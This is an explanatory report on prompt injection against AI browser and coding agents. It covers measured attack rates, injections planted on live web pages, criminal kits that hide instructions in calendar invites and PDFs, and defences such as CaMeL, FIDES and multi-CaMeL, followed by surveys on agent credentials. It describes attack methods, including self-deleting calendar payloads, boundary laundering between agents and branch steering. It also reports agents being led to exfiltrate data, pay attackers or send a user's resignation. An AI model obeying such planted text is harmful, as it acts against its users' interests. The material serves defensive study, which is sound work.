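VentureBeat reported a 31 percent success rate for attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards. Professional attackers tested the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on its successor, Opus 5, succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. By Saban's method, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 percent. The result is also for Anthropic's own software,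 so another company's browser built on the same model might be easier to attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but it also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

Outsiders contributed to some of this evidence. The benchmark in which the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5 comes from Gray Swan, a separate firm. The automated browser attacks on the extension were Anthropic's own. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. Their involvement does not by itself confirm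 any injection rate. The model also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

VentureBeat noted that other developers did not break down injection rates by setting as the Opus 4.8 card did. Outside tests give only rough figures for OpenAI's and Google's models. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded up to 92 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues' revised attacks succeeded in 65.23 percent of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 92.87 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these models is its developer's newest, and the rates are for the models alone, without the protections in ChatGPT's extension or Chrome's auto browse.

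Readers cannot use these figures to rank products, or even Anthropic's own models. Sonnet 4.5 has an attack success rate of 13.8 percent in Anthropic's account of its browser extension and 49.36 percent in a figure that Saban quotes from the Sonnet 4.6 system card. The first is the share of attacks that succeeded, while the second is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, probably counting any scenario where at least one of many attempts worked. In coding, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in one test, while 7.03 percent of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in another. That difference may well be due to a stronger attacker or a different setup more than to a weaker model.

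### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers looked for phrases common in injections, used a Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

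The genuine injections included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, and attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A small number were designed to steal data, and some contained commands for the agent to delete the user's files. Google judged them unsophisticated and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so the increase could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it would have missed Reddit-style attacks in private groups and any sent by email.

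In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which classifies the injections that the team's monitoring found on web pages by what the attacker wanted. The largest group, 28.6 percent, only tried to make an agent produce irrelevant text. Another 14.2 percent tried to destroy data, and 9.5 percent tried to get past AI systems that screen content. These are shares of the injections Unit 42 found, so they do not show how common injections are on the web.

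One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 calls this the first such attack seen in real use, but knows of no confirmed case of one succeeding against a working ad reviewer.

Another firm, Forcepoint, found ten malicious texts on live sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One gave an agent full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had described a PayPal injection for the same amount a month earlier, so both firms may have counted the same attack. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools.

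Google and Forcepoint searched for stock phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Current models often refuse those commands, as the MemGhost tests showed, and an injection disguised as a routine step might not contain one. The searches therefore probably find the crudest attacks and miss better ones. BrowseSafe++ has a similar bias because filters chose its pages. It also does not report how many pages the agent read in total, so it cannot show how often a user's agent encounters an injection.

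### Tools for sale and known losses

Criminals have begun to sell software that writes injections. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools, sold on closed forums, that produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported Proofpoint's findings to a wider audience in August.

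The calendar tool hides instructions in a meeting agenda that tell the agent to upload data and then delete the instructions. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. Proofpoint doubts that all the tools work. In one PDF, for example, the hidden text sits where an agent might not read it. The company had seen little use of injection in actual attacks, and suggests that criminals have not switched to it on a large scale because deceiving people still works well.

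The security firm Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67 percent over that time, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The figure combines all three topics, and a post about an attack is weak evidence that anyone carried it out.

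A July 2026 case from Zscaler, another security firm, comes closest to a theft of any in these reports. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that pretended to offer a programming library and contained hidden instructions for visiting agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and tested it with 26 models in an isolated environment. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

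The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount on the site, so Zscaler could not show that any agent had paid. Google, Unit 42 and Proofpoint also identified no victim who had lost money or data to planted text.

Some losses may have gone unnoticed. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept the fee small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A bank would record such a payment as an ordinary purchase by the account holder, and the user might never check why the agent made it.

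## Defences against injected instructions

Developers can use training and detectors to make an agent less likely to obey injected instructions, or they can limit what the agent can do if it obeys. Limits in the surrounding software apply even when an attacker has fooled the model, but they also prevent the agent from doing some tasks that users want done.

### Training a model to refuse

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained Atlas's agent to resist injection. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that writes injections, and improved it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. The process worked as follows:

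1. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns the agent's actions and written reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over criminals because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders never see. It found attacks that ran for tens or hundreds of steps, and methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply. While preparing it, the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

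OpenAI gave all Atlas users the retrained model in December 2025 but published no success rates from before or after the update. Zenity reported two complete attacks on Atlas 20 days after the announcement, though it may have developed them on the earlier version.

OpenAI still says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and hopes to make attacks harder and more expensive. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the aim in Fortune (2025) as staying "ahead of our adversaries".

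Resistance that a model learns in training may also weaken on unfamiliar tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, on two benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0 percent on AgentDyn, where the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions it finds during the task. Under attack, the model completed about 80 percent of tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4 percent on AgentDyn.

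### Detectors and reminders

Besides running a detector, developers can repeat the user's request after each piece of outside text or mark that text as untrusted (spotlighting). *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the effects of these measures from published AgentDojo runs, in which the agent used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

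| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Injection detector | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Spotlighting barely helped, and 40.2 percent of attacks still succeeded. The detector stopped most attacks, but with it running, the agent completed over a third fewer ordinary tasks.

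Some detectors interfere less than others with an agent's ordinary tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested an agent on 32 tasks with two fixed attacks. Without a guard model, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of the 32 ordinary tasks. With one guard model, 4 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

With the tool filter, a model chooses the tools that the task needs and withholds the rest before the agent starts. An agent that only has to summarise email then has no tool for sending money. However, the filter cannot help if the attack needs the same tool as the user's task, as with the false invoice.

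Attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting their text to a known defence. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks still fails as a security measure, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1 percent. He adds that nobody would accept that failure rate in a defence against SQL injection.

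### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, defends against prompt injection without having to recognise an attack. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. A planner decides which tools to use but never reads outside text, which is handled by a second model that has no tools.

Suppose a user tells the agent to send Bob the file he asked for in his last email, at the address he gives there. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

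1. The planner reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the file name and address in it, fetches the file and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The second model reads the email and returns the file name and the address.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from the email.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks the rules. One rule might allow email only to addresses that the user already trusts, and require the user's approval for any other.

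Now suppose Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger, and the message contains a planted sentence asking the agent to send the payroll file to the stranger as well. The second model may be fooled, but it cannot send anything. The planner never reads the sentence, so the program contains no step for a second email.

The stranger might instead claim that Bob has a new address. The program then runs as written, but with the wrong address. Willison's original design would have sent the file to the stranger. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email and, because the user does not already trust that address, asks the user before sending the file.

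The planted text could also change the file name, so that Bob receives the payroll file. To prevent this, CaMeL needs a rule about who may read each file. It can label the data with its permitted readers, and the interpreter then checks the recipient against that label. CaMeL therefore depends heavily on its rules, which someone has to write and maintain.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that starts with a public note saying a customer is rich, then deletes the note if the customer's balance is low. If the note remains, it reveals that the balance is not low, but CaMeL still labels it public and lets the program send an email based on it.

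A second gap is in the software around the interpreter, which runs a program again after a failure. An attacker who can see whether the rules blocked a run can learn one bit of secret information, such as whether a number is above a certain value, and could learn the whole secret from enough repeated runs. Exploiting either gap requires a particular kind of program, which an attacker would probably struggle to get from a planner that never reads the attacker's text. The gaps still show that CaMeL's guarantee is incomplete.

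Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a system that tracks labels through every operation. They gave a machine-checked proof that data an observer is not allowed to see cannot affect what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Developers can make exceptions but must write each one explicitly so that others can review it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent built this way succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

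### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The planner has to write the full program before it sees any data. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on today's to-do list, the planner cannot write the steps because they depend on what is in the list. An ordinary agent would read the list first and then decide what to do.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) report that it completed no tasks on AgentDyn. All three studies presented competing defences, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, so the results may underestimate what a well-tuned CaMeL could do.

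Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are probably better at anticipating what a task will require.

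However, these tests used CaMeL without rules about where data may go. Without those rules, CaMeL still prevents a stranger from adding an action, but not from replacing Bob's address. Garby and colleagues found that turning the rules on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed.

### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose one step at a time, so it can respond to some of what it finds. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. SOPGuard later used a similar method to track data between websites.

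When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result counts as untrusted if either piece was untrusted. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then a summary of both is open only to Bob and Carol:

*{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}*

Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against rules. A basic rule allows consequential actions, such as sending money, only if they depend entirely on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who are allowed to read it. A firm can also set different rules for different parts of an action, such as requiring a message to have a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in its body.

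If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. A separate model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, that model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A planted instruction could produce a false answer or meeting time, but it could not make the planner send an email.

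Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without the restriction to yes-or-no answers. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
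| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the rules switched on, an ordinary agent performs poorly because it loses access to many tools as soon as it reads untrusted text. FIDES avoids some of that loss by hiding the text. With OpenAI's o1, a model better at multi-step reasoning, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent. Many of the remaining failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file.

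The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without rules and none against FIDES with rules. But they had labelled every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted. A firm would have to decide which sources to distrust without knowing where an attack would come from. Someone could also still infer information from the order in which an agent using FIDES calls its tools.

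### Protected agents that misled one another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested whether a group of agents is safe when CaMeL protects each one. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers planted a request in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

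The attack passed through the group in three steps:

1. The database agent returned its results, including the planted sentence. Its planner never read them.
2. The orchestrator had its second model summarise the results, then inserted the summary into a message telling the notification agent to send it to Julie. The orchestrator's planner did not read the text either.
3. The notification agent treated the orchestrator as its user, so its planner read the whole message. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outsider.

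CaMeL had worked as designed inside each agent, but the orchestrator's message turned untrusted text into a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can occur in any hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use tool results in the requests they send one another.

Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. In another test, text planted in public data was meant to make a database agent open a private database. The attack, which required the agent to change its own plan, failed in all five trials.

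Protection extends to the whole group if agents never place tool results in another agent's instructions. The researchers propose multi-CaMeL, which enforces this by splitting each request into an instruction and a set of variables that the receiving planner cannot read. For example, the instruction might be to send the provided content to the provided recipient, with the content and recipient passed as variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output, and the variables keep their labels as they move between agents.

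In a larger test, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. The completion rate for the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with individual CaMeL.

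No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but that result covers only the benchmark's attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and the researchers warn against treating that as general resistance. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL and works for AI Sequrity Company, so the team is not entirely independent of the system it tested. The study still identifies a serious weakness in using CaMeL separately on each agent.

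The proposal so far covers only hierarchies in which agents call one another directly, which excludes agents that exchange messages as equals or share memory, like those in the accounts office. The tests also left out rules about where data may go. Without such rules, multi-CaMeL could stop a stranger from adding a second payment but not from redirecting the genuine one, so the firm would still need its authorisation checks between agents.

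### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

A developer can write rules for a tool with a clear purpose, such as "send email". Rules are harder to write for a browser agent, which mostly clicks on points on a screen, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer this way.

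The planner writes a complete program before it sees the screen, with branches for possible situations such as a cookie notice or a login page. The program then queries a second model about what is on the screen, and the interpreter uses the result to choose a branch. The programs averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system retained up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

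Planted text cannot add a step to such a program, but it can influence which branch runs. An attacker could make an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The program already contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

Researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and asking a second model to check the first one's answer. They also designed attacks against each check. A page's code can present an advertisement as a cookie notice, and an altered image can mislead the model that reads the screen. They conclude that defences against this kind of manipulation can only reduce its chance of success, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

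### What browser makers have added

In December 2025 Google described two measures for Chrome's agent that resemble parts of CaMeL. One is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the main model plans and can veto any that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered text of the page, so instructions injected into a page cannot reach it directly.

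The second measure, Agent Origin Sets, limits the sites the agent can use for a task. Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. For the train to Leeds, the lists might include a timetable site but not the user's bank. The part of the system that approves new sites does not read untrusted page text.

These measures should make it harder for text on one site to send the agent to an unrelated one. They offer less protection if the attack is on a site the task requires, or if the planned action seems to serve the user's request. Zenity's August 2026 attacks on Gemini in Chrome, one of which deleted cloud servers, suggest that Google's defences still had gaps in the version Zenity tested.

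A simpler measure is to keep the agent out of the user's accounts. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas launched with a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's credentials, and a Watch Mode, which was meant to keep users aware and in control on sensitive sites. OpenAI recommended logged-out mode for any task that did not require an account, and otherwise advised users to sign in only to the sites they needed. An agent that is not signed in to Gmail cannot read the user's mail, even if a web page tells it to. However, many of the tasks that make an agent useful, such as answering mail, require it to be signed in.

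OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in February 2026, restricts how data can leave ChatGPT. It limits web browsing to saved copies of pages. ChatGPT therefore sends no live requests to outside sites, and an attacker cannot collect data by getting the model to open a web address that contains it. This removes one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, but planted text could still distort an answer or mislead the user.

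Developers can also block whole categories of site. At launch, Anthropic's Chrome extension blocked sites offering financial services, adult content and pirated material. Category blocks protect users who never change their settings, whereas Perplexity's site block only covers sites that a user adds. However, category blocks do not cover webmail or workplace systems if the developer wants the agent to work there.

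For the remaining actions, agents often ask for confirmation, for instance before sending an email or completing a purchase. This works only if users read the requests, and people tire of frequent ones. Even experts make mistakes when tired, and Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Users would probably pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them, but the content of each request matters too. A request to approve sending a file to Bob would not reveal that someone had changed Bob's address. It would have to include the new address and show that it came from an email. CaMeL and FIDES keep the information needed to do this, while an agent that puts everything into one record may not.

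### The Rule of Two and Gartner's advice

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, gives developers a way to decide when an agent needs supervision. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have no more than two of these within a session. If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

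The rule resembles Willison's three conditions, but it also covers changes such as deleting a file or making a payment. Under it, an agent that summarises strangers' emails and can read the user's files could not send anything. An agent that pays invoices from a trusted list could work without reading outside email.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent with no private data could read a planted instruction and post abuse on a public forum. When agents work together, a firm has to apply the rule to the whole group, as with Willison's conditions.

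In *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* (December 2025), the technology advisory firm Gartner took a stricter approach and told security chiefs to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. It warned that these browsers can send page content, browsing history and open tabs to an outside AI service, and that planted instructions can make agents act against the user's interests. It also worried that employees would have agents complete their compulsory security training.

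The usual objection to a ban is that employees who find an agent useful may run it on a personal computer, where the firm cannot restrict its access or keep records. The NordLayer case gives this some support, since an employee created a new token to get around a limit on an AI assistant. But a single case does not show how common such evasion is, and blocking agents on company computers would still keep them out of sessions that staff open on those computers. A firm could reduce the incentive to evade the ban by allowing one approved agent, with short-lived credentials and access to a few low-risk sites.

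### Can design rule out an attack?

OpenAI expects a long contest in which developers find attacks, retrain their models and make the next attack more difficult. It says the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees "challenging". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to focus on limiting the damage, according to Tech Digest. Costa and colleagues argue that banks, hospitals and large companies need fixed rules with guaranteed effects, because a lower chance of attack is not enough for them.

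The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. CaMeL and FIDES are designed on the assumption that attackers will fool the model with planted text, so they limit what happens when it is fooled. OpenAI also uses fixed limits, including the one that stopped Atlas from pressing Amazon's final purchase button.

A well-built system can rule out attacks in which a stranger's text adds an action that the user's request did not call for. To do so, it must track every route by which data moves, including messages between agents. It can also use rules about data to stop a false address or account number if it has a trusted record to check against. It cannot use such rules to determine whether a summary of a dishonest web page is true.

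The main disagreement is about how much usefulness to give up. Zhang and Lu designed ATrust to avoid CaMeL's loss of usefulness. It starts with the user's request and gradually admits outside information that the task needs. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.80 to 4.37 percent, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. But ATrust uses a trained model to select relevant information, so an attacker can try to make planted text look like a necessary step, as Trail of Bits did with Comet.

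The best defence may therefore depend on the task. A firm knows in advance how it pays an invoice, so it can fix the steps and specify which records may supply the account number. Someone researching a holiday wants the agent to follow leads that nobody could list beforehand. In that case, it is safer to keep the agent signed out of the user's accounts and let the user make the booking.

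## What surveys show about enterprises' confidence in securing non-human identities

A firm can restrict an agent only if it knows that the agent exists and which credentials it holds. Several surveys since 2024 have asked IT and security staff how well their organisations manage this. The share of respondents who expressed high confidence ranged from 8 to 82 percent, depending on who answered and what they were rating. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell identity-security products.

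### The 79 percent with low or moderate confidence

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, ran five of the surveys, each for a different vendor. One was for Oasis Security, which sells software for managing non-human identities. It was conducted online in August and September 2025 and received 383 responses from IT and security professionals. The alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents rated their confidence in preventing attacks through non-human identities as low or moderate.

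"Ill-equipped" is a strong word for the 79 percent with low or moderate confidence, since someone with moderate confidence may think their firm is doing reasonably well. Neither the press release nor the summary in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) gives separate figures for low and moderate, though the summary adds that 12 percent were highly confident. The split may resemble the one in the Alliance's 2024 survey, where the middle answer, moderately confident, was the most common at 42 percent, and 32 percent were "somewhat" confident.

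In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), 8 percent of respondents were highly confident that their older identity systems could manage the risks of AI and non-human identities, and nearly half were "somewhat confident." The press release's claim that 92 percent are not confident therefore seems to include everyone who did not choose the top answer.

The survey's questions about practice are easier to interpret. Of the organisations surveyed, 78 percent had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, though some may have had an informal one. Only 14 percent had fully automated the process, and 27 percent did it entirely by hand. More than 16 percent did not track new AI identities.

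After a possible leak, 24 percent of survey respondents took more than a day to rotate or revoke the credential. The attacker's agent in the Microsoft case began taking data within five minutes.

### Whether identity systems can manage agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 285 survey responses in September and October 2025 for Strata Identity, which sells software for managing human and agent identities. Eighteen percent of respondents were highly confident that their current identity systems could manage agents effectively, 35 percent were moderately confident and 29 percent were slightly confident. The remaining 18 percent had no confidence or were unsure.

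The same survey found that 84 percent doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. Strata reports that fewer than half were "somewhat confident" of passing, and the 84 percent probably includes them. Many respondents were also judging systems that had not yet been tested much. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 40 percent of organisations had agents in production and 31 percent were running pilots or tests.

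Strata's account overstates the data in two places. The Alliance reports that 44 percent of organisations use or plan to use fixed API keys for agents, but Strata says that 44 percent already use them. Strata also claims that nearly 80 percent of organisations deploying agents cannot tell in real time what those agents are doing. It appears to infer this from the 21 percent that kept a real-time inventory of agents. However, an inventory need not record what agents do, and another 32 percent had one that was not updated in real time. A more direct measure is that 28 percent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments.

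The Alliance ran a further survey in January 2026 for Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software. It received 228 responses. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) lists the identities that agents used:

| Identity the agent uses | Organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
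| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Respondent unsure | 12% |

These figures add up to 174 percent, so respondents could choose more than one answer. The 43 percent may include a firm that runs one old agent on a shared account and gives every other agent its own identity.

The survey's best-known result is that 68 percent of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agents from humans, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) instead reports that these respondents could not "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. If "very clearly" was the highest answer option, some of the 68 percent may be able to tell the two apart most of the time.

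In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), 81 percent of respondents agreed that manipulated prompts could make an agent reveal credentials. Only 18 percent said they based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Responsibility for agents' access was also scattered, with only 9 percent naming the identity team as the main owner.

### How often firms rotate credentials

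The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed over 500 security professionals for a report published in March 2026. Of the respondents, 85 percent were in the United States, and 76 percent of organisations reported growth in non-human identities (*2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reported this as a 76 percent increase in the identities themselves. The survey figure doesn't measure the size of the growth, since a firm that had added a single service account could have reported growth.

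SANS asked organisations what share of these credentials they rotated every 90 days. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) gives two of the answers below, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the share who did not know. The remaining row is the percentage left after subtracting those three.

| Credentials rotated every 90 days | Organisations |
|---|---|
| More than three quarters | 8% |
| Between half and three quarters | About 18% |
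| Fewer than half | 59% |
| Respondent did not know | 15% |

In the SANS survey, about 26 percent of organisations rotated at least half of their credentials on this schedule, and the other 74 percent rotated fewer or did not know. These answers do not support SANS's claim that 92 percent fail to rotate the majority, a figure that counts everyone outside the group that rotated the largest share.

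The corrected figure is still high. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that firms often avoid changing credentials because they fear breaking a service account and causing downtime. But the survey question fits long-lived keys better than tokens that expire within an hour and so need no quarterly rotation. A firm that had moved most of its agents to such tokens might not have known how to answer.

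SANS also found that 73 percent of organisations were using agents or other automations that need credentials, but that no single control, such as human approval or an audit trail, was in use at more than 40 percent.

### Okta's surveys

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* covers 306 chief information security officers and other senior security executives in six countries, with data finalised in June 2026. Respondents rated statements on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Okta counts 47 percent as confident that they can identify all the agents in their environment, 46 percent that they can control what those agents reach, and 45 percent that they can authorise individual actions. Each figure falls below 30 percent if only "strongly agree" answers count.

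21 percent managed agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and 20 percent left it to the team that had deployed the agent. Only 26 percent could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes.

Some of Okta's comparisons between countries rest on very few people. Okta describes German executives as the most confident in their oversight of agents, although 58 percent of them placed their own firms in the two lowest of four maturity levels. Germany supplied 8.5 percent of the sample, or about 26 people. Okta also reports that only 12 percent of American executives, about five people, felt fully aligned with their boards on AI risk.

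Okta also hired the research firm AlphaSights to question 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 27 percent agreed that their identity systems were fully equipped to govern agents and other non-human identities at scale. A firm with sound but incomplete controls might well have disagreed that it was "fully equipped." AlphaSights then asked about Cross App Access, a protocol that Okta promotes, and 95 percent said a standard of this kind would improve their confidence.

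### Why high confidence ranges from 8 to 82 percent

Two other surveys from 2026 found much more confidence. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran one for Token Security, which sells security for agents. It received 418 responses in January, and 68 percent reported high confidence in their ability to see their agents. For Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, and 82 percent were very confident that they could discover non-human identities with access to their production systems.

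| Survey | When | Respondents | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Astrix | June 2024 | 818 | Preventing attacks through non-human identities | 15% highly confident |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Oasis | August to September 2025 | 383 | Preventing attacks through non-human identities | 12% highly confident, 79% low or moderate |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Oasis | August to September 2025 | 383 | Whether legacy identity systems can manage AI and non-human identity risks | 8% highly confident |
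| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | September to October 2025 | 285 | Whether current identity systems can manage agents | 18% highly confident |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | Whether agents have suitably limited access | 57% moderately or highly confident |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | Seeing their agents | 68% highly confident |
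| Okta with AlphaSights | January 2026 | 150 | Whether identity systems are fully equipped for agents | 27% agreed |
| SANS Institute | Published March 2026 | Over 500 | Practice: credentials rotated every 90 days | 8% rotate more than three quarters |
| Okta | Data finalised June 2026 | 306 | Identifying all agents | 47% confident |
| Delinea | Published 2026 | 2,001 | Finding non-human identities in production | 82% very confident |

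Much of the range in confidence comes from differences between the tasks people rated. Confidence was highest for finding identities and lowest for preventing attacks and managing risks. Finding an API key is easier than stopping a thief from using it, so an IT manager could be very confident about the first task and still doubt the second.

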